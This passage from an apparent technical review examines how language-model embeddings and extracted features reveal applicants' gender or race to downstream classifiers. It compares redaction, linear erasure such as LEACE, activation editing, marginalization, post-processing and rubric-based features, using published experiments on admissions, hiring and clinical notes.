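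A high score doesn't show that the extractor did anything clever, because the wording of a text may give the group away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, re-examined probes that other researchers had built to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal vectors of Llama 2 Chat. They were right 94% to 98% of the time. But a classifier that only counted short strings of text in the conversations was right 92% to 98% of the time. (The conversations were role-played to reveal these attributes, so real users would probably be harder to classify.)

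A two-stage classifier carries the same risk wherever the information comes from. The comparison is still useful for choosing a remedy, because switching to another embedding model probably won't help if the wording alone identifies the group.

### What simple classifiers find in embeddings

In *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer (2026) ran such probes on eight datasets, using embeddings from 11 model families, including Llama, DeepSeek and OpenAI's embedding models. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect probe and equals the share of texts that have the label for random guessing. The table gives the range across families for linear probes.

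| Texts | What the group label records | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Online biographies | Gender, judged by pronouns | 0.97–1.00 |
| Statements of stereotypes (three datasets) | The group the statement is about | 0.24–1.00 |
| Tweets | Use of African American English | 0.50–0.94 |
| Online comments | Groups the comment mentions | 0.16–0.60 |
| Hate-speech data (two datasets) | Groups the post targets | 0.08–0.31 |

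The near-perfect result for biographies may only show that a probe can detect "he" or "she", because the gender labels came from pronouns. The lowest scores are hard to interpret because they depend on how common each group is. A score of 0.20 is no better than chance for a group that appears in a fifth of the texts, but ten times chance for one that appears in 2% of them. Inconsistent annotation could also have lowered these scores. The labels behind them record whom a post is about, whereas the question for an admissions programme is what an essay reveals about its author.

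*Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) trained logistic regression and decision trees on embeddings of Reddit comments and found that gender and age were easier to predict than personality.

Schröder and colleagues also compared the linear probes with small neural networks. The linear probes did better overall, but by a negligible margin, and the networks did better on the online comments, the largest dataset. So logistic regression, though simple, can use most of the group information that these researchers could find.

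OpenAI's text-embedding-3 models did best on most of the other datasets but were no better than guessing at recognising African American English, and training failed for several other model families. The researchers suggest that information about dialect may not survive into a model's last layer. If so, those embeddings would be unlikely to carry dialect bias into a classifier, but a failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent.

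Other clues to group membership are often stronger than names. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), linear probes on a small Llama model detected writing style associated with gender with a score above 0.975, where guessing gives about 0.50. Their best score for the gender of the name at the end of the message was 0.717. Writing style affected the model's answers, but the name did not. A counterfactual test that swaps only names would have missed the effect of style.

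Words that look neutral can also reveal gender. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German résumés written by language models. After the researchers anonymised the résumés and made the wording gender-neutral, a regression on word frequencies could still predict gender well, partly from words such as *Fachkraft* ("skilled worker"). Ethnicity was only weakly predictable. Because language models wrote these résumés, the clues may reflect the models' habits more than differences between real women and men. However, Isley and colleagues could also predict gender from real applications after redacting them.

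### Gender and race inside language models

In an embedding, a word can become a proxy for group membership because the language model associates it with a group, even if the word is a poor predictor of who belongs to that group in the data. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) traced such associations by copying a model's internal activity while processing one text into its processing of another.

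Researchers prompted OLMo-7B, an open model, to describe patients with multiple sclerosis, and 94% of the patients it described were women, compared with about 76% of real patients in the United States. They then replaced the model's activity at the disease's name, in one middle layer, with an amplified copy of its activity at the word "Male" in "The patient is Male". After that, every patient it described was a man. Activity copied from "prostate cancer" worked just as well, even outside medicine, where it changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about professions such as nurse and secretary. So the model's activity at the name of a disease can carry a general signal for maleness.

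The signal for race was spread over more layers than the signal for gender and was harder to change, but both affected predictions. For the same gender-neutral hospital notes, the share of patients the model classified as at risk of depression was 3.5 percentage points higher with a "female" signal than with a "male" one. The share was about 8 points higher with a "Black" signal than with a "white" one. Both figures varied considerably with the wording of the question.

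In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) found links between race and stigmatising concepts. They ran hospital discharge notes through two Gemma 2 models and used a sparse autoencoder to break the models' internal vectors down into thousands of components. They trained a logistic regression to predict from these components whether a patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race, but the single most predictive component had an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger.

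This component responded to "African American" and, in the smaller model, to conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It also responded to cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds. Artificially strengthening it raised the share of patients that the model classified as at risk of becoming belligerent by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening a component for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger. None of the models' written explanations mentioned race.

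Suppose a hospital trains a logistic regression on embeddings like these. A note about cocaine use would shift a white patient's embedding in the same direction as the words "African American". If the classifier learned to put weight on that direction from biased past decisions, it could disadvantage Black patients whose notes never mention race, along with white patients whose histories the language model associates with Black people.

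*Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) found that three open models internally linked indirect cues in clinical notes, such as a patient's language or country of origin, to places like Haiti and Moscow, and linked direct mentions more to racial labels. Reversing the activity of the neurons most closely associated with race changed some biased predictions but left much of the effect in place, because the information was spread well beyond those few neurons.

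### Concept leakage

Readable features can reveal a group through *concept leakage*, in which a feature's values carry information beyond its stated meaning. Researchers have mostly studied leakage in concept bottleneck models that classify images. These models first predict named concepts, such as a bird's wing colour, and then use only those concepts to predict the outcome, such as the species.

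*If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) illustrates leakage with a model that classifies celebrities in photographs as men or women. Its "young" feature also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model identify men. Someone reading the model's explanation would think it had used the person's age.

A graded score can carry information about group membership because different values can stand for the same answer. If 0.80 and 0.95 both mean "probably young", the feature can be right about age while the difference between the two values also reflects group membership. A yes-or-no feature would give both cases the same value.

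Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, demonstrated this with artificial data. They trained a small network to predict a yes-or-no concept that had no relation to the final label. When a second classifier received the network's probabilities, it predicted the label with 86% accuracy. When it received only yes or no, accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. The network had never been trained on the label. Points with different labels simply lay at different distances from the boundary between yes and no, so they got different probabilities. (The second classifier compared each point with its nearest neighbours. Logistic regression would have recovered less, because the label did not rise steadily with the score.)

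The researchers also repeated an earlier experiment with handwritten digits. They gave a model trained to recognise only 3s and 4s images of other digits. Its probabilities for 3 and 4 were still enough to tell odd digits from even ones 67% of the time.

Yes-or-no answers usually lower accuracy, though sometimes only slightly. In Park (2026), *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, switching to them lowered accuracy from 69.6% to 68.8% on one image collection and from 39.3% to 38.0% on a harder one. Group information can still leak through these answers if an extractor says "yes" more often for applicants from one group than for equally good applicants from another.

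Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that the extracted values give about the label beyond what the true values give:

$$I(y;\hat{c}\mid c) = H(y\mid c) - H(y\mid \hat{c},c)$$

Here *c* stands for the true concept values, *ĉ* for the extracted ones and *y* for the label, and *H* is the remaining uncertainty about the label. To estimate the measure, they train one classifier on the true values and another on both the true and extracted values, then compare the classifiers' prediction errors. They tested the measure mainly on synthetic data, where it sometimes gave impossible negative values for small samples.

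An auditor could predict group membership instead of *y*. Suppose impartial readers' clarity scores predict gender no better than chance, but adding the extractor's scores raises the accuracy to 65%. The extractor's scores must then depend on something other than clarity that is related to gender. This test requires people to score a sample by hand.

Debole and colleagues measured leakage by starting with the concepts least related to the label and checking whether the extracted values predicted the label better than the true values did. They found that accurate concepts could still leak, so checking a feature's accuracy is not enough to rule out leakage.

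### Does leakage affect a prompted extractor?

Developers of image models often train the concept extractor and the final classifier together, so the extractor learns to include anything that predicts the label in the concepts. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, found more leakage when this training put less weight on getting the concepts right. A prompted language model doesn't have this source of leakage because it never trains on the programme's labels. A weaker version could return if a system keeps revising its rubric to improve accuracy, since it would tend to keep features that leak.

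But Lockhart and colleagues' network hadn't been trained on the final label either. Like that network, a prompted extractor computes each score from the whole input, so a graded score can contain information beyond what it is meant to measure. In the earlier example of a strong essay scored under two names, only the weighted average revealed the name, not the whole-point score.

Parisini and colleagues also describe leakage between concepts. In language models that grade essays, this would appear as a halo effect, and there is some evidence of one. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), language models' overall scores sometimes matched human ratings of a particular quality better than their scores for that quality did.

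Such correlations do not prove a halo, since good writers tend to be good at several things. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tried to remove these real differences statistically. The remaining correlation between scores for different qualities averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 depending on the model. These figures are uncertain, because the halo measured for the same human raters ranged from 0 to 0.26 under one calibration and from 0.36 to 0.59 under another.

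Longer rubrics may make the problem worse. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes how each added criterion creates more ways for criteria to interfere with one another. In their main tests, Rao and Callison-Burch had their models judge one criterion at a time to avoid halo effects.

None of these essay-scoring results shows how well the scores reveal a writer's group. But if dialect lowers the overall impression, a halo effect would lower the scores for preparation and leadership as well as clarity, making several features proxies for dialect.

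### A defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a model that uses nothing else will often be inaccurate. In a bird-recognition task with only 22 concepts, a model restricted to them was right 47.6% of the time. A model with 500 additional unnamed numbers was right 73.3% of the time and predicted the named concepts almost as well (AUROC 0.937 versus 0.939).

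The leaky model also used the concepts in much the same way as the non-leaky model. On average, the two shared 4.3 of the five inputs with the largest weights for each species, compared with 4.5 for two non-leaky models trained from different random starting points. People could still improve the prediction by correcting a wrong concept, if training had prepared the model for such corrections.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if it supplies information about the label that the concepts lack, while keeping the information about each named concept in its own place. This is a good argument when the label is a fact, such as a bird's species. In admissions, the label is a reviewer's decision. If the reviewers favoured men, gender is part of the missing information that predicts their decisions, and leaking it would count as benign. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that fairness concerns are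 legitimate and does not try to rebut them. A programme with an incomplete rubric can add a named feature for whatever is missing, which may recover some of the accuracy in a form that people can check.

### The limit on information

Whatever the extractor does, features computed from a text alone can't reveal more about a person's group than the text does, and predictions can't reveal more than the features. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality:

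$$I(G;\hat{Y}) \le I(G;X) \le I(G;T)$$

*G* is the group, *T* the text, *X* the features and *Ŷ* the prediction. *I* measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Random variation in the extractor's answers doesn't affect the limit. But if the system also uses a postcode or a photograph, the limit becomes what the text and that extra input together reveal about the group.

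A language model stays within this limit, although its background knowledge may make it appear not to. An essay that mentions Wellesley College reveals more to a reader who knows that it is a women's college, but the information was already in the text. The extractor can turn that information into a form that a simple classifier can use. In an example from Garg's comparison that doesn't involve groups of people, a classifier that counted strings of text learned to recognise true statements about which number is larger, but was no better than chance on statements about Spanish translations. Probes trained on a language model's internal vectors were right 97% of the time on the same test.

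The limit does not guarantee fair treatment, because unequal decisions require very little information. With equal numbers of women and men, a person's gender is one bit of information. Shortlisting 20% of the women and 30% of the men requires only about 0.01 bits about each applicant's gender, and most applications contain far more than that.

Decisions based on features can be unfair even when the features reveal nothing about group membership. Suppose true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and averages 0 in group A and 0.5 in group B. If the extractor underrates everyone in B by 0.5, the scores have the same distribution in both groups, so no probe can tell the groups apart and the demographic parity gap is zero. But if the programme admits the top 20% by score, applicants from A need a true quality of 0.84 and applicants from B need 1.34. It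 would admit someone from A with a true quality of 0.9 and reject someone from B with 1.2.

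## Can information about the group be removed from the features?

Developers can remove some information about group membership, but each method works only on certain signals or for certain classifiers. They can edit the text before extraction, change the embedding afterwards, or correct the classifier's predictions. In this section, "bias" means a difference between groups in predictions or error rates.

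### Redacting the text

*Redaction* removes signals of group membership from a text before the extractor reads it. Isley and colleagues had a language model mark the applicant's name and every signal of gender in an application, and supply male, female and neutral substitutes for the gender signals. This let them produce several versions of each application, including a gender-neutral one, which is the redacted version.

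If two applications differ only in the signals that redaction removes, they are identical after redaction, so the system treats them alike, apart from random variation in the extractor's answers. This guarantee holds for any extractor and classifier.

Redacted text can still reveal an applicant's group. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added one line about membership of a college's alumni network to anonymised résumés. Several language models were more willing to interview applicants from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, than applicants from Georgetown and Emory, where most students are white. A college can also signal prestige or region, but race probably explains part of the difference, because the difference shrank when the researchers suppressed the models' internal signal for race. An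 admissions programme could hardly redact the college, because it is also a qualification.

Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, warn that deleting words can also break a sentence's grammar and leave the model with text unlike its training data. They also found that the ready-made redacted version of a popular collection of biographies removes only a small set of gendered words. Replacing words with neutral substitutes avoids most of the grammatical damage, but someone still has to find everything in the text that signals the group.

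### Projecting the group out of an embedding

*Linear erasure* changes the embedding instead of the text. One method is iterative null-space projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*. It trains a linear classifier to predict the group, then removes the direction that the classifier used. If *w* holds the classifier's weights, each embedding *x* becomes

$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

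Now *w* · *x*′ is zero for everyone, so this classifier gives everyone the same output. A newly trained classifier can usually still predict the group from some other direction, so the method repeats the step until no linear classifier does better than guessing. Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds for a set of word embeddings and 300 for embeddings of biographies.

One well-chosen projection can do the same job. According to *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), removing the direction between the two groups' average embeddings protects about as well as 35 rounds and disturbs the rest of the embedding less. *LEACE* (2023) supplies the theory: no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, under any of the usual training losses, if and only if the groups have the same average embedding. The method of the same name, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes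 the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the embeddings. For two groups, its formula reduces to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

where μ is the overall average embedding, δ is the difference between the two groups' averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the embedding vary together. The fraction measures how much an embedding resembles one group rather than the other, and LEACE moves the embedding back along δ by that amount.

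For a two-stage classifier, this guarantees that both groups have the same average log-odds, whatever weights the regression learns, but their admission rates can still differ. In the earlier example where the extractor was exact for group A and noisy for group B, the average scores were already equal, so LEACE would change nothing. A single cutoff would still admit about 16% of A and 24% of B.

The guarantee is also exact only for the people whose embeddings went into the averages. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that for new people, the squared size of the leftover difference grows with the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples. A programme with 4,096-number embeddings and a few hundred past applicants of known gender can therefore expect little protection.

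Equal averages don't imply equal error rates either. *LEACE* reports a test on biographies, in which logistic regression predicted people's professions from the embeddings of BERT, an early language model. True positive rates for women and men differed by 19.8 points (a root mean square over the professions). Erasing gender information from the embeddings cut this gap to 8.4 points and lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. But refitting the regression to the erased embeddings raised accuracy to 78.1% and widened the gap again to 15.8 points. A programme would normally fit its classifier to the erased embeddings, so 15.8 points is the more relevant figure.

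This probably happened because erasure equalised the averages across all the biographies, but not within each profession. A refitted classifier can use the gender differences that remain among, say, surgeons. Ravfogel and colleagues had tried to prevent this by training each round's gender classifier on a single, randomly chosen profession. In their experiment, the gap fell from 18.4 points to 9.5, but accuracy also fell further, from 80.9% to 75.2%.

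### What linear erasure leaves behind

A non-linear classifier can recover much of what linear erasure hides. In the experiment with word embeddings, 35 rounds of projection lowered a linear classifier's accuracy at recognising gender from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an example where a curved boundary separates the groups after LEACE. The guarantee therefore covers logistic regression but not decision trees or gradient boosting.

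Suppose that on a plot of two features, everyone from group A is in the upper right or lower left quarter, everyone from group B is in the other two, and both groups have the same average. LEACE doesn't change the features, and no straight line separates the groups. But a decision tree that splits on one feature and then the other separates them perfectly.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, call a set of features *log-linearly guarded* if logistic regression can't predict the group from them. If the outcome is yes or no and the groups are of equal size, the earlier limit of 2*a* − 1 on the gap in selection rates still applies, with *a* as the accuracy of the best linear probe. They use the same four quarters to show that with more than two outcomes, even logistic regression trained on guarded features can leak information about the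 group.

This protection does not extend to a programme with four outcomes, such as reject, waitlist, interview and admit. A regression could assign one outcome to each quarter of the plot, and anyone who knew the outcome would know the group. In an experiment on erased embeddings of biographies, researchers deliberately trained classifiers with four to eight outcomes to reveal gender, and the outcomes revealed it almost completely. Ordinary classifiers that chose between two professions revealed much less, and the experiment does not show how much an ordinary classifier with four outcomes would reveal.

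*Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces the linear probes with neural networks and uses their gradients to decide what to remove. But *LEACE* conjectures that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, blocking every non-linear classifier would also destroy useful information.

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two methods for removing gender bias from word embeddings. Both methods sharply reduced bias by their inventors' own measure, but the distances between supposedly neutral words still reflected gender, and Gonen and Goldberg could recover the bias from them. Tokpo and colleagues later found the same problem in BERT and a related model. Each debiasing method lowered some measures of bias but not others, and none consistently made the finished classifiers fairer by itself. A developer should therefore check an erasure method with a different kind of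 probe from the one it was designed to defeat.

### Editing the extractor while it reads

Researchers have also applied projection inside a language model while it processes a text. (This leaves the model's weights alone, unlike the retraining methods discussed earlier.) Karvonen and Marks found a direction for race by comparing a model's average internal vectors for texts about Black and white people, and did the same for gender. At every layer, they then replaced each internal vector *v* with

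$$v' = v - (u \cdot v - b)\,u$$

where *u* is the direction, scaled to length 1, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. Every text then has the same neutral value along *u*.

The researchers tested this on hiring decisions. With simple prompts that told the models not to discriminate, the models treated applicants who differed only in race or gender nearly equally. Adding realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, made interview rates differ by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female applicants. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. The edit reduced the differences to below 2.5 points in all four open models they edited, and usually to below 1. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

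Edits of this kind have helped less in credit decisions. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) asked open models to set interest rates and approve loans for applicants who differed only in race. Adding a corrective vector to the models' internal states narrowed the racial gap by a third on average and by 70% at most.

Both studies measured the models' own decisions, but a two-stage classifier would use features from the edited model. Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage experiment showed that a model's features can differ between groups even when its decisions don't. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which companies selling closed models don't provide.

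### Averaging over versions of the text

*Marginalization* keeps the group signals but averages over them. The system scores a male and a female version of each application and uses the average:

$$\bar{h}(X) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,h(T(X,m)) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,h(T(X,f))$$

As before, *h* is the whole system and *T* is the operation that rewrites an application. The applicant who had a probability of 0.65 under a man's name and 0.45 under a woman's now gets 0.55 under either name, and the programme shortlists her.

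If the rewriting is consistent, a counterfactual test that uses the same *T* always gives exactly zero, because both versions of an application lead to the same pair of texts. This holds for trees and neural networks as well as logistic regression. The extractor also reads ordinary prose about a man or a woman, rather than neutral prose that might be unusual in its training data.

Marginalization requires at least twice as many calls to the extractor, and it misses the same signals as redaction. If *T* leaves the nursing degree or the rugby team in place, both versions contain it. Averaging also doesn't correct the classifier's weights. If the classifier learned from biased reviewers to undervalue public service, it will undervalue it in both versions.

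### Adjusting the predictions

*Fair post-processing* leaves the features alone and changes how the system turns predictions into decisions. Suppose a programme with equal numbers of women and men wants equal selection rates. Let *p̂* be the predicted probability that the reviewers would favour an applicant, and *q̂* the predicted probability that the applicant is a woman. The most accurate rule with equal rates shortlists an applicant if

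$$\hat{p} + \lambda\,(2\hat{q} - 1) > 0.5$$

and the programme chooses λ to make the rates equal. With λ = 0.05, someone whom the system is certain is a woman needs a *p̂* above 0.45, and someone whom it is certain is a man needs one above 0.55. A man whose application resembles a typical woman's gets part of the same advantage.

In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) built such a system from closed as well as open language models. They asked each model to predict the outcome and to guess the person's group, with questions like "Given the income is >$50k, what is the race?" The features were the model's probabilities for the possible answers, recalibrated with logistic regression. They then used a standard fairness algorithm to train a small classifier on these features. The classifier needs only four features when the outcome is yes-or-no and there are two groups.

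They used GPT-4o, two Llama models and a Gemma model on five datasets. On one, the task was to detect toxic online comments without wrongly flagging comments about some religions more than others. The table describes the other four. The gaps are in percentage points and are for the most accurate classifier on each dataset, so they show how much unfairness the algorithms had to remove.

| Dataset | Prediction | Groups | Parity gap | Odds gap |
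|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Sex | 17.7 | 8.3 |
| ACSIncome | Income above $50,000 | Race (five categories) | 30.5 | 31.5 |
| COMPAS | Reoffending | Race (two categories) | 22.0 | 21.8 |
| BiasBios | Occupation (28 options) | Sex | 9.0 | 49.0 |

The accuracy lost depends on how far a developer narrows the gap, so Xian and colleagues plot accuracy against unfairness. A crude way to narrow any gap is to give some randomly chosen people the most common answer, whatever the classifier predicts. The fairness algorithms generally lost less accuracy than this for the same reduction in the gap. With fewer than 1,000 training examples from Adult, the four features gave a better trade-off than embeddings or the original table, but with more data they gave a worse one than either.

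Removing the model's guesses about group membership usually made the results worse. One exception was COMPAS, where the guesses were poor and a probe could identify race from the model's answers with a balanced accuracy of only 65.6%. Another was BiasBios, where the occupation probabilities alone were enough to predict sex with a balanced accuracy of 87.7%. So the fair classifiers mostly benefited from having more information about the group. This could be a practical obstacle because some extractors refuse to guess a person's race, as Claude Haiku 4.5 often did.

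Post-processing controls the decisions themselves, so it works with any downstream classifier. It can target equalized odds instead of equal selection rates. It needs enough training data that resemble future cases and, if it targets equalized odds, fair labels.

### Does removal force equal selection rates?

If the features contained no information about the group, every possible classifier would select both groups at the same rate. Critics object that this is wrong when the groups differ in their qualifications. In the master's programme's first year, the reviewers favoured 20% of the women and 30% of the men. Any classifier that selects equal shares of women and men must differ from the reviewers' decisions on at least 50 of the 1,000 applicants, so its accuracy can't exceed 95%.

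He and colleagues prove a related result for linear erasure. Suppose that within each group, the applicants whom the reviewers favoured score *d* higher on average than those they rejected. Write *m* for the average score of a group's rejected applicants. Erasure makes the groups' overall averages equal, so

$$m_{\text{women}} + 0.2\,d = m_{\text{men}} + 0.3\,d$$

Women must therefore score 0.1*d* higher than men, both among rejected applicants and among favoured ones. If *d* is 2, women score 0.2 higher in log-odds than men who received the same verdict from the reviewers. The difference disappears only if reviewers favour equal shares of women and men, or if the score doesn't distinguish favoured applicants from rejected ones.

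Erasure lowers accuracy more when the group and the outcome are more closely related. Ravfogel and colleagues showed this by classifying tweets as happy or sad and varying the share of happy tweets that were in African American English. When the share was 50%, erasure lowered accuracy from 76% to 75%. When it was 80%, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%, although the gap in true positive rates also fell, from 45 points to 15.

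He et al. propose removing only the group differences that remain among people with the same label. They tested this on chest X-rays, trying to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others, so ordinary LEACE also removed information needed for the diagnosis. The new version recovered most of the lost accuracy. In admissions, though, it would also keep any favouritism in the reviewers' labels.

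Defenders of equal rates reply that the measured qualifications may be biased. Suppose women's scores are 0.5 lower on average. Equalising the averages corrects an error if the women are just as good and the extractor underrates them, but it introduces an error of the same size if the scores are accurate. The scores look identical in both cases, and past decisions can't settle the question if the reviewers shared the extractor's bias. To justify equal rates on these grounds, the programme would need evidence of bias that erasure doesn't provide, for example from careful readers who rescore a sample without knowing the applicants' gender.

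### When removal prevents a correction

In the earlier worked example, training on fair labels corrected for an extractor that underrated group B by 0.5, but only if the features indicated who belonged to B. Removing that information can help or harm, depending on the source of the error.

If names cause the extractor to underrate group B, redaction and marginalization remove the cause, and the classifier has nothing left to correct. But suppose dialect causes the underrating, and the only feature that reveals the group comes from the name. Before redaction, the regression learns from fair labels to add back the missing 0.5. After redaction, dialect still lowers the scores, but the regression can no longer identify which scores to raise, so the gap returns to 0.47.

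LEACE would remove this gap by making the groups' average scores equal, which is correct here because the two groups are equally good. It would be wrong in the earlier case, where group B is better by 0.5 but the extractor's error hides the difference. If another feature reveals the group in that case, a regression on fair labels restores B's advantage, and a programme that admits the top 20% takes 134 applicants from B and 66 from A. LEACE would erase that feature and leave the scores unchanged, since their averages already match. The programme would then admit 100 from each group, and 34 applicants from B would lose their places to weaker applicants from A.

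## How far does the choice of features control the bias?

Redaction, erasure and post-processing all start from features that reveal a person's group. A developer can instead, from the start, give the classifier only features relevant to the decision. When Isley and colleagues did this with real applications and deliberately biased labels, almost none of the bias reached the predictions. In this section, "bias" mostly means label bias and the part of it that a classifier passes on. There is much less evidence that well-chosen features protect people whom the language model misjudges.

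### An artificial advantage for men

The researchers treated the admissions officers' scores for the 1,112 applications as the truth. Most applicants got between 10 and 17 points out of 20. The researchers then made biased copies of the scores. They added a random number with average *b* and standard deviation 1 to each man's score, and subtracted a number drawn the same way from each woman's score. A man therefore ended up an average of 2*b* points ahead of a woman with the same true score. The researchers raised *b* in steps from 0 to 2.5.

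They trained ridge regressions on the biased scores and "admitted" the 20% of applicants with the highest predictions, about 222 people. Because they had kept the original scores, they could check how good the admitted class really was, which a programme with biased reviewers can't do.

The features in the basic version were embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, with 250 numbers each for the résumé, transcripts, letters and essays, plus some structured data such as test scores. The features did not include gender, but Isley and colleagues could predict gender from them with an AUROC of 0.996. As *b* grew, the share of women in the admitted class fell, reaching effectively zero at *b* = 2.5. The average true score of the class also fell, because weaker men replaced stronger women.

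### A formula for the inherited bias

Suppose an applicant's features imply a probability π that the applicant is a man. The best prediction of the biased score is the best prediction of the true score plus the expected advantage, which is *b* for a man and −*b* for a woman, or *b*(2π − 1) on average. Rewriting an application from female to male raises π and therefore raises the prediction. Averaged over all applications, this gives

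$$\text{bias}_T(h) = \text{bias}_T(\mu) + 2b \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(T(X,m)) - \pi(T(X,f))\big]$$

Here bias*ᴛ* is the result of the counterfactual test, *h* is the classifier trained on biased scores, and μ is the same classifier trained on the true scores. The last factor is how much the features change when someone changes the gender signals in an application.

Isley and colleagues estimate the baseline, bias*ᴛ*(μ), at −0.64 points and the shift at 0.91. With *b* = 1, the formula gives −0.64 + 2 × 1 × 0.91 = 1.18, so the male version of an application scores 1.18 points higher than the female version. (The first version of the paper, from May 2026, had −0.67 and 0.912, which gives about 1.15.) The baseline is uncertain by 0.56 points either way, but the shift is much more certain. With a shift of 0.91, each extra point of *b* adds about 1.8 points of bias.

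At *b* = 0.35, the two terms cancel. A counterfactual test would then find no bias, although the labels favour men by 0.7 points.

The formula assumes that the advantage depends only on the applicant's gender. When that is true, it holds almost exactly for ridge regression, because fitting one regression to the sum of two sets of labels gives the same predictions as fitting each set separately and adding the results. Random forests followed the formula less closely.

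The researchers also tried an open embedding model, mxbai-embed-large-v1. Its features revealed gender almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.982 for ranking men above women. But when only the gender signals changed, the predicted probability shifted by only 0.67, so each extra point of *b* would add 1.3 points of bias instead of 1.8. An auditor therefore can't infer the size of the shift from the AUROC.

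The negative baseline arose without any artificial label bias. The classifier favoured the female versions of applications, but the officers did not clearly favour women. Among applicants with the same rubric features, men scored 0.17 points higher than women (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.41). In the first version of the paper, the baseline bias effectively disappeared when the classifier also had the rubric features, which include past academic performance. So probably the embeddings captured grades poorly and the regression used signs that an applicant was a woman as a proxy for the stronger records of the women in this pool. This bias came from the representation, but it need not reflect any gender bias in the embedding model.

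### Six sets of predictions

The rubric replaced the embeddings with the 396 readable features. The researchers compared it with three of the methods for removing group information and with a classifier that used both the embeddings and the rubric.

| Version | Counterfactual bias | Admitted class |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Rises with *b*; about 1.2 points at *b* = 1 | Almost no women at *b* = 2.5; quality falls |
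| Embeddings of redacted text | Zero by construction | Label bias still affects who gets in |
| Marginalized predictions | Zero by construction | Many fewer women and weaker preparation than with the rubric |
| Embeddings made uncorrelated with gender | Moderate | Lower true scores than with the rubric |
| Embeddings plus rubric | Rises with *b* | Less accurate about true scores than the rubric alone |
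| Rubric | Close to zero | Most balanced by gender, highest true scores |

Redaction left enough clues to predict gender with an AUROC of 0.813. Since the redacted version passes the counterfactual test by construction, the test can't measure how those clues affect predictions for real applicants. The formula can give a rough estimate if π is averaged over actual men and women instead of rewritten applications. Assuming equal numbers of men and women and normally distributed gender scores, the labels at *b* = 1 add about 1.6 points to the gap between men's and women's average predictions with the original embeddings, 0.6 with the redacted ones and 0.1 with the rubric. In this calculation, redaction would block well over half of the label bias.

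Marginalization did better than the other methods for removing information, but it also removed the baseline. At *b* = 0, averaging the two versions of an application lowers a woman's prediction by about 0.32 points and raises a man's by the same amount. If being female was a proxy for good grades, this penalises women for qualifications they have.

The protection came from keeping gender information out of the classifier's inputs, so adding the rubric to the embeddings didn't help much. The regression could still use the gender information in the embeddings to fit the biased labels.

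The rubric itself predicted gender with an AUROC of only 0.617. Under the same assumptions as before, this corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 58%, so selection rates based on these features could still differ by 17 percentage points. Some of the information that predicts gender is legitimate. For example, the rubric records each applicant's major, and the business, economics and engineering majors in this pool were disproportionately men.

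The main pattern also held for lasso regression (a linear model that drops many features), for random forests, and when the artificial advantage went to white applicants. In that last case, the researchers could test only who got in, not how the predictions responded to changed racial signals. General-purpose embeddings predicted race with an AUROC of 0.919. The class chosen with the rubric was competitive on applicants' earlier grades and standardised test scores, but not always the best.

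### Why fewer features can be more accurate

The classifier with both embeddings and rubric predicted the biased labels more accurately than the rubric classifier did, but it predicted the true scores less accurately, even though it had all the information the rubric classifier had.

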